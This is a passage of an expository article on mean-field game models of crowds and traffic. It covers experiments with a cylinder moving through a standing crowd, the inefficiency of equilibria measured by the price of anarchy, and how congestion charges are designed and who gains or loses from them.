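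For traffic, the error depends on how much one car adds to the travel time. In a small road network that Guo and Laurière use, the time to drive along a congested road is proportional to 1 + v/4, where v is the number of vehicles on it. A driver who joins two others raises the travel time by 17%, from 1.5 to 1.75 times its value on an empty road. A driver who joins 25 others raises it by 3%, from 7.25 to 7.5 times that value. The mean-field driver ignores this effect, so the model is questionable for four cars and reasonable for fifty.

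The mean-field version is also much faster to solve. With 50 drivers, twenty rounds of a standard algorithm for finite games took about 120 seconds, compared with 0.076 seconds for twenty rounds of mirror descent on the mean-field game. Guo and Laurière matched the number of rounds, not the accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy. Although their approximation theorem doesn't cover this game, a modeller can measure the error by simulating 50 drivers who all follow the mean-field policy and computing how much time one of them could save by choosing differently.

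### A cylinder in a standing crowd

These tests all use simulated beaches, buildings and roads, with no real people. Evidence on real crowds comes from experiments in which a cylinder moves through a group of people standing close together, something like a person pushing through a concert audience. *Pedestrians in static crowds are not grains, but game players* (Bonnemain, Butano and colleagues, 2022) compares three models with data from these experiments, at an average density of 2.5 people per square metre.

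People mostly stepped sideways. The crowd thinned in front of the cylinder and behind it, and became denser on either side. Bonnemain and colleagues mention a film of protesters in Hong Kong making way for an ambulance, which shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale.

The first model treats people as grains in a layer of vibrating discs. The cylinder pushes the discs forward and they pile up in front of it. Simulations based on "social forces", in which people repel one another at a distance, give much the same result. In the second model, each person avoids the next collision, assuming that everyone else will keep their current velocity. This opens a gap ahead of the cylinder, but people make it by walking away in the direction the cylinder is moving rather than stepping aside.

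The third model is the simplest kind of mean-field game, with a movement cost that grows with the square of speed, a crowding cost proportional to density, and noise. People cannot enter the space occupied by the cylinder. In this model, people step aside and the density changes as it does in the experiment.

The difference comes from the backward equation, which lets people account for costs well in the future. Suppose the cylinder moves at 0.5 metres per second and moving at speed s costs ½s² per second. Staying ahead of the cylinder costs 0.125 per second for as long as it keeps coming. Stepping aside by 0.4 metres over two seconds costs 0.04 once, plus the cost of a few seconds in a denser crowd. People who look only as far as the next collision don't compare these costs.

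Apart from the size and speed of the cylinder, two numbers determine the model's prediction. One is the distance over which the density returns to normal after a disturbance. The other is a typical walking speed, defined so that moving at twice that speed costs as much per second as standing in the average crowd. The model fits best when the distance is short compared with the cylinder's radius and the walking speed is low compared with the cylinder's speed. The low walking speed means that people have to start moving early.

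This is good evidence that people in a dense crowd plan further ahead than the next collision, but weaker evidence for the mean-field game in particular. Bonnemain and colleagues chose the two numbers to fit the data and judged the fit largely by comparing maps of density and velocity. They acknowledge that other collision-avoidance models, or other settings of the one they used, might do better. The comparison also covers only the steady pattern around a moving cylinder, averaged over many runs, and not the cylinder's arrival or departure. They expect mean-field games to work poorly where individual bodies matter, because these games describe a crowd as a density rather than as individuals.

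They also simulated people boarding a crowded metro train. Shortly before the doors close, the people nearest the doors squeeze in and the others stay on the platform, leaving a gap between the two groups. A photograph from the Lyon metro shows the same gap. The resemblance is suggestive, but it is based on one photograph and no measurements.

### When people cannot see it coming

A mean-field game assumes that agents know how the crowd will move, so it should be less accurate when they don't. The same experiments included this case. At a density of about 3.5 people per square metre, participants either faced the cylinder, faced random directions, or stood with their backs to it and were told not to anticipate. When they faced random directions, the low-density region in front of the cylinder was shorter. When they had their backs to it, they piled up in front of it much as grains do.

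*Discounted Mean-Field Game model of a dense static crowd with variable information* (Butano, Appert-Rolland and Ullmo, 2023) represents this by discounting future costs at a rate γ, so that people look ahead by roughly 1/γ. The pile-up appears when this time is shorter than the time the crowd needs to make way, which is the recovery distance divided by the typical speed. In the simulations, the crowd needs 2 units of time, presumably seconds. People facing the cylinder look ahead without limit, those facing random directions by 2 units, and those with their backs turned by only 0.17. The simulated patterns resemble the experimental ones in all three cases.

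Butano and colleagues present this as the effect of adding a single parameter. That is accurate for the random directions, where they changed only γ. For people with their backs turned, they also doubled both the recovery distance and the typical speed to improve the fit. In that case the experiment changed both what people could see and what they were told to do, so it can't show which change shortened their foresight.

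The extra parameter, γ, also makes the model harder to refute. If γ is zero, the predicted density must be the same in front of the cylinder as behind it, which roughly matches the data from people facing the cylinder. The model can produce either a gap or a pile-up once γ is free to vary. A more demanding test would estimate the parameters at one density and cylinder speed and then predict the pattern at another.

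Butano and colleagues note that comparisons between mean-field crowds and experimental data are rare. The two studies described here share several authors and use the same series of experiments, in which the crowd stands still and has nowhere to go. They provide little evidence on how people choose between beaches, exits or roads, where a crowding cost has to predict people's choices. *Mean-Field Games Modeling of Anticipation in Dense Crowds* (2024), from the same group, calls for further experiments or data analysis on long-term anticipation and suggests that such anticipation may help cause or prevent stampedes.

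## Measuring the harm and setting a charge

Even a correctly predicted equilibrium may be wasteful. On the two beaches, everyone has the same cost at equilibrium, 1.5, but people at A do more harm to others than people at B. When one more person joins a share m of the population at some place, she bears the crowding cost g(m) and raises the cost for everyone already there at the rate g′(m), which adds m g′(m) to their total cost. With g = 2m, a person at A adds 1.5 to other people's costs and a person at B adds 0.5. Moving someone from A to B leaves her own cost unchanged, since the two places are equally good for her, and lowers the total cost to others by 1.

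Now suppose that one authority, the planner, chooses for everyone and wants the lowest social cost, meaning the average cost per person over the whole population. The planner keeps moving people until the full cost of a person, V + g(m) + m g′(m), is the same at both beaches:

4a = 1 + 4(1 − a), so a = 5/8.

This split is the planner's optimum. People at A have a cost of 1.25, people at B have a cost of 1.75, and the social cost is 1.4375 instead of 1.5.

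The planner's optimum satisfies the equal-cost condition of an ordinary game with crowding cost g(m) + m g′(m), so any method that finds an equilibrium can also find the optimum. For a power cost g = c m^q, the harm m g′(m) is q times g, so the planner acts as if people minded crowds q + 1 times as much as they do. On the one-dimensional beach with k = 8 and g = m, doubling the crowding cost spreads the towels over 0.71 of the beach instead of 0.5, and the social cost falls from 4 to 3.77.

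### What the energy leaves out

The equilibrium minimises the energy, which is different from the social cost. On the two beaches, crowding adds a² + (1 − a)² to the energy but 2a² + 2(1 − a)² to the social cost. In general, the energy contains G(m), the antiderivative of g, and the social cost contains m g(m). G(m) would be the total crowding cost if people arrived at a place one at a time and each bore only the cost she found on arrival. In fact everyone bears the final cost g(m), so the total is m g(m). The difference is the harm that later arrivals do to earlier ones. For a power cost with exponent q, G(m) is m g(m)/(q + 1), so the energy includes half of the crowding cost when g = 2m and a fifth when g = m⁴.

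Some papers call the energy a measure of welfare. In *On Social Optima of Non-Cooperative Mean Field Games*, Li, Zhang and Zhao (2016) study agents whose cost includes their own state multiplied by a term that depends on the population's average state. They prove that when this term rises with the average, the equilibrium solves a convex "social welfare" problem. Their welfare function adds the costs that agents bear individually to a single system-wide cost of the average state, so it does not equal the agents' total cost.

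The total crowding cost m g(m) is the right measure of the harm only if none of it is a payment to someone else. Suppose that households choose when to charge their cars, and the price of electricity always equals the cost of generating one more unit. Whatever households pay above the cost of generation goes to the generators, so society loses only the cost of generation. The equilibrium minimises the sum of that cost and the households' own inconvenience, so it is efficient. On a crowded beach, the discomfort people suffer is not a payment to anyone, so all of m g(m) is a loss and the equilibrium is inefficient.

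### How much an equilibrium wastes

The usual measure is the price of anarchy, the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the social cost of the planner's optimum. For the two beaches it is 1.5/1.4375, or about 1.043, but it can be much larger. Suppose one road always costs 1 and another costs m, the share of drivers on it. Everyone takes the second road at a cost of 1, although sending half of them each way would lower the average to 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, and Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it is never higher in routing games with linear costs. If the second road costs m⁴ instead, the ratio rises to 2.15, because the last few drivers on a road with a steep cost add a lot to the other drivers' costs.

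The price of anarchy can change even when the waste does not. Adding 10 to the cost of both beaches changes nobody's behaviour and leaves the waste at 0.0625, but it lowers the ratio from 1.043 to 1.005. With a logarithmic crowding cost, the social cost can be negative, and the ratio is then meaningless. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, therefore study the difference between the two social costs.

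They ask first when there is no waste at all. Their model has noisy movement over a finite period, on a space that wraps around at its edges, and a crowding cost F(x, m) separate from the cost of moving. The equilibria are efficient from every starting density exactly when the harm one person does to the others is the same wherever she stands. That makes sense because the population is fixed: if everyone does the same harm everywhere, no rearrangement can reduce it. An equivalent condition is that the crowding cost has the form

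F(x, m) = Φ(m) + δΦ/δm(x),

where Φ is a smooth function of the whole density, and δΦ/δm(x) is the rate at which Φ changes when a little of the population's weight moves to x, drawn from everywhere in proportion. The cost of moving doesn't appear in the condition. If the final cost depends on the crowd, it must have the same form.

The logarithmic cost passes this test, as a direct calculation shows. For g(m) = log m, the harm m g′(m) is m · (1/m) = 1 at every density. Taking Φ(m) = ∫ m log m dx gives

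δΦ/δm(x) = log m(x) − Φ(m),

and adding Φ(m) leaves log m(x), as required. Cardaliaguet and Rainer's theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes that the cost varies smoothly with the whole density, while log m depends on the density at one point and has no lower limit. They say that their results extend to local costs but do not write out the proof. For this cost the energy gives a separate argument. The antiderivative of log m is m log m − m, and the integral of m over space is always 1, so the energy equals the social cost minus a constant. Whatever minimises one minimises the other. Among local costs that depend only on density, the logarithm is the only one with this property, apart from multiples of it and added constants, since m g′(m) has to be constant.

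Other common costs fail the test. A neighbourhood average, ∫ K(x − y) m(y) dy, passes only if the kernel K is constant, in which case everyone counts equally wherever they are and there is no crowding to avoid. The equilibrium can also be inefficient when the cost is the same for everyone. Suppose people near the entrance of a beach light barbecues and the smoke drifts over the whole beach. Each person's cost rises with the share of people at the entrance, wherever she lies, so the smoke gives no one a reason to move. Cardaliaguet and Rainer show that such a cost is compatible with efficiency only if it does not depend on how the crowd is distributed.

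An inefficient cost can still produce an efficient equilibrium in some cases. For example, if people spread evenly along a circular promenade where no place is better than another, they all do the same harm, whatever g is.

For the remaining cases, Cardaliaguet and Rainer give a lower and an upper bound on the waste. Let D measure how uneven the harm is at equilibrium, defined as the root-mean-square gap, over places and times, between the harm done at a place and the population's average. When the final cost does not depend on the crowd, the waste is at least a constant times D⁴ and at most another constant times D. The lower bound leaves out a short interval at the start, and the upper bound requires the average crowding cost to be a convex function of the density. The waste is therefore small when the harm is nearly even and cannot be zero when the harm is clearly uneven.

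The two powers are far apart, and the two-beach example suggests how the waste behaves between them, though it is a one-shot game without noise. If the bus costs f instead of 1, a person at A does f more harm than a person at B, and the waste is f²/16. Halving the fare therefore cuts the waste to a quarter, while the bounds alone would allow anything from a half to a sixteenth. The constants in the bounds also depend on the details of the game, so a modeller can't use them to estimate the waste without solving both problems.

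*Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Graves and Tan, 2018) solves both the equilibrium and the planner's problem for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In one of these games, each agent's state drifts upward at a rate equal to its own value plus the population's average, and the agent exerts effort to push it back. The cost per unit of time is half the sum of the squares of the state, its distance from half the average, and the effort. Everyone starts at 1, and the game lasts one unit of time, with a similar cost on the final state. With noise of size 1, the formulas give a social cost of 3.44 at equilibrium and 3.35 for the planner, a price of anarchy of about 1.028. At the start, agents push back at an average rate of 3.36, while the planner would have them push at 4.20. Agents push less at equilibrium because each ignores how her own state adds to everyone else's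 upward drift.

This is not a crowding game, so 1.028 is a poor guide to the inefficiency on beaches. The limiting cases are more useful. As the penalty on effort becomes very large, the price of anarchy tends to 1, because neither the agents nor the planner can do much. As the average pulls more strongly on each agent, the ratio grows without limit, so dynamic games have no general upper bound like the 4/3 for routing with linear delays.

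### Walking too slowly

Under strict congestion, where the crowd makes movement costly, the harm takes a different form. Carmona, Graves and Tan mention that Achdou and Laurière illustrated the inefficiency numerically in a congestion model. A small calculation shows where the inefficiency comes from. Suppose people enter a corridor of length 1 at a steady rate of one unit of population per unit of time. Walking at speed s through density m costs ½(m + 1)s² per unit of time, and being late costs 1 per unit of time. If everyone walks at speed s, the density is 1/s.

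A walker who takes the density m as given does best at speed √(2/(m + 1)). The only equilibrium speed is 1, which gives a density of 1 and a cost of 2 per crossing. If everyone walked at 1.41, the density would fall to 0.71 and each crossing would cost 1.91. People walk too slowly because someone who hurries leaves the corridor sooner and makes it emptier for the rest, but gets none of that benefit. The price of anarchy, the ratio of these two costs, is about 1.045.

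At the optimum, each person in the corridor adds 0.71 per unit of time to the others' costs. Charging everyone at that rate for time spent in the corridor makes 1.41 each person's best speed. Someone who stops to read her phone has no movement cost, but she hinders the walkers as much as anyone else and should pay the same rate.

### Building the charge

The planner can't just announce the better split, because on the two beaches at a = 5/8, anyone at B would save 0.5 by going to A. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) defines the price of instability as the average saving a person could make by deviating from the planner's optimum. This is that optimum's exploitability, and here it is 0.1875, since three eighths of the people could save 0.5 each.

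A charge equal to the harm removes the incentive to switch beaches. At the optimum, the harm is 2 × 5/8 = 1.25 at A and 2 × 3/8 = 0.75 at B. With these charges, everyone's total cost is 2.5 at either beach. Since everyone must choose a beach, only the difference between the charges affects behaviour, so a charge of 0.5 at A alone produces the same split.

A charge can be useful without being exact. If the charge at A is d and B is free, the share at A is (3 − d)/4 and the waste is (0.5 − d)²/4. The best charge is therefore 0.5, but a charge of 0.25 already removes three quarters of the waste. A charge of 1 wastes as much as no charge, because it sends half the town to B and brings the social cost back to 1.5.

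In a game over time, the planner solves the same minimisation as for the energy, with G(m) replaced by m g(m). The forward equation stays as it was and the backward equation becomes

−∂u/∂t + ½|∇u|² = V(x) + g(m) + m g′(m).

Here u is the cost to everyone, herself included, of a person's presence at x from time t onwards, rather than her own expected cost alone. The charge m g′(m) varies with place and time, and she pays it at each instant along her path. If the final cost depends on the crowd, she also pays a charge at the end.

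Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues construct the charge for costs that depend smoothly on the whole density. The charge for a person at x is the population average of how much each person's cost changes when weight moves to x. For a neighbourhood average this is ∫ K(y − x) m(y) dy, up to an amount that is the same for everyone. If the kernel is symmetric, the charge equals the density she perceives, so it doubles her crowding cost. If the kernel is asymmetric, the charge can differ greatly from the density she perceives. For example, someone playing music upwind of a crowd may hear nobody but should still be charged for everyone who hears her. For agents with quadratic effort and noisy movement, they prove that the game with this charge has the same solution as the planner's problem, provided the planner's equations have a single solution. The charged game is also a potential game, even when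 the original is not.

A regulator may not want to impose the whole charge at once. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues multiply the charge by a factor λ between 0 and 1, and prove that if the costs satisfy Lasry–Lions monotonicity, the social cost never rises as λ increases. In the two-beach example, charging half the harm at each beach (λ = 1/2) puts two thirds of the town at A and lowers the social cost to 1.444, achieving eight ninths of the possible gain. The first part of a charge produces most of the gain because it moves the people whose departure helps the others most.

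The authority can post the charge in advance, as a timetable computed from the planner's optimum, or adjust it as the crowd forms. The two charges agree at the optimum but not elsewhere. A posted charge adds a fixed cost to the place, so if g is increasing, the game still has only one equilibrium and the effect of the charge is predictable. A charge that adjusts to the crowd changes the crowding cost to g(m) + m g′(m), which need not be increasing even when g is. Suppose discomfort levels off, with g(m) = 1 − e^(−m). The full cost then rises to 1.14 at density 2 and falls after that, because one more person hardly worsens a place that is already about as unpleasant as it can be. Such a charge can create several equilibria in a game that had one. The posted charge avoids this, but it will be wrong when the forecast behind it is wrong, for example on an unexpectedly sunny day.

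### When people can stay away

Now suppose people can stay at home at a cost of 1.6. Without charges, everyone still goes to the beach, because going costs each person 1.5. The planner would keep 45% of people at home and send 40% to A and 15% to B, for a social cost of 1.235.

A charge of 0.5 at A alone still sets the right difference between the charges at the two beaches, but it keeps only 15% of people at home and leaves the social cost at 1.325. To reach the optimum, the charges must equal the full harm, which is 0.8 at A and 0.3 at B. The logarithmic cost needs no charge when the population is fixed. But if people can stay at home, the planner has to charge 1 for going out, wherever they go, because going out does a harm of 1 and staying at home does none.

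*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) studies games in which people also differ in how much they value each destination and can always choose not to travel. Its result applies when a traveller's payoff is the value of the destination minus the cost of congestion. If the total congestion cost on each road (the number of users times the cost to each) is a convex function of the number of users, charges on individual roads make the planner's optimum an equilibrium. Each charge is the harm one more user does, plus a price for the road's capacity if the road is full, like the price under a density limit.

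The simplest case has one road. People value the trip at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1, and travelling costs x, the share of people on the road. Those who value the trip at more than x travel, so x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/2. The planner also counts the harm each traveller does to the others, which is another x, and so wants only people who value the trip at more than 2x to travel. That gives x = 1/3, which a charge of 1/3 achieves. The total value of the trips minus their cost rises from 0.125 to 0.167. With only one road, the number of travellers depends on the level of the charge, since there is no second charge to compare it with.

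### When people mind the crowd differently

The harm a driver does depends on how many people she delays and how much each of them minds, so an authority has to know both to charge for it. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) examines this problem for drivers who value their time differently. William Sandholm showed that when all drivers value time equally and gradually switch to better routes, a charge that always equals the current harm leads them to the optimum from any starting point. When drivers value time differently, the same rule may fail even if the authority can see exactly who is on each road.

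An example with two identical roads shows why. The travel time on each road equals the share of all drivers using it. Half the drivers are impatient and value time at 3, and the other half value it at 1. If both groups split evenly, each trip takes 0.5 and the social cost is 1. A planner can reduce the social cost to 0.958, the minimum, by putting five sixths of the impatient drivers on road 1, which then carries 5/12 of the traffic, and everybody else on road 2, which is slower.

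At the even split, however, one more driver does the same harm on either road, so the charges are equal, no one has a reason to switch, and the wasteful split is still an equilibrium. Fujishima shows that this can happen because the social cost is not a convex function of who goes where, and the even split is a saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass. Under the gradual adjustment he studies (replicator dynamics), if a few extra cars take one road, the imbalance soon disappears. If the two groups become slightly sorted between the roads, the sorting grows, but in this example it grows about 18 times more slowly than the imbalance shrinks. Drivers would probably leave the even split eventually, but only after a long time paying charges that achieve nothing.

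A fixed charge of 0.5 on road 1 does better. Saving a little time is worth 0.5 to impatient drivers but not to patient ones, so the charge separates the groups and makes the planner's arrangement the only equilibrium. Fujishima proposes an intermediate charge for an authority that can count cars but not tell the drivers apart. The authority assumes that each road has the mix of drivers it would have at the optimum, and computes the harm from the number of cars. In the example, this charge is 3 times the share of traffic on road 1 and 9/7 times the share on road 2. At the even split, the charges are 1.5 and 0.64, which don't measure the harm correctly but do give drivers a reason to move. Fujishima proves that for two groups and a simple road network, drivers reach the optimum from any starting point under this charge. The authority must still know how people's values of time are distributed,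 perhaps from wages.

### Who gains and who loses

A charge reduces the total cost, but the people who pay it may still be worse off. The table gives the outcomes on the two beaches, per head of population. A negative charge on a beach is a payment to people who go there.

| Charge at A | Charge at B | Share at A | Each person's cost, with charge | Revenue | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
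| 0 | 0 | 75% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 62.5% | 1.75 | 0.3125 | 1.4375 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 62.5% | 2.5 | 1.0625 | 1.4375 |
| 0.1875 | −0.3125 | 62.5% | 1.4375 | 0 | 1.4375 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the authority charges 0.5 at A and keeps the money, everyone's cost rises from 1.5 to 1.75. This includes people who never go to A, because B is now more crowded. Only the authority gains, although it collects more than people lose in total and so could compensate everyone and still have money left.

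The same happens in any one-shot game in which identical people must each choose a place, the crowding cost rises with density, and the charges are never negative, provided the charges change the distribution at all. Some place must then gain people. That place costs more than before, and since people now choose it, every other place in use must cost just as much. Everyone is therefore worse off before the authority returns any revenue. The main exception is a place where people already lose time queuing. If visitors to a full beach queue until the wait is as bad as the trip to the other beach, a fee equivalent to the wait can replace the queue. Nobody is then worse off, and the authority collects revenue equal to the value of the time people used to lose.

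When people value time differently, some may gain from a charge even without a refund. On the two roads, the charge of 0.5 makes road 1 faster by 1/12, so only a driver who values time at more than 6 would gain. Neither group in the example values it that highly, and the cost rises from 1.5 to 1.75 for impatient drivers and from 0.5 to 0.58 for patient ones. Everyone who stays on the free road loses.

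Returning the money in equal shares leaves everyone better off on the two beaches, with a cost of 1.4375 each, but it leaves some people worse off on the single road. There, the charge of 1/3 raises the cost of a trip from 1/2 to 2/3, and an equal refund gives each person 1/9. The half of the population that did not travel even before the charge gains the whole refund. Those who value the trip at more than about 0.61, nearly two fifths of the population, lose more than they get back, and most of them still travel and pay the charge.

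If the authority shares the money only among those who used to travel, each receives 2/9, which more than covers their loss of at most 1/6. The refund must not depend on whether the person travels today, or it would cancel part of the charge. The authority therefore needs a record of who travelled before the charge, and people who expect such a refund have a reason to travel more while it compiles the record.
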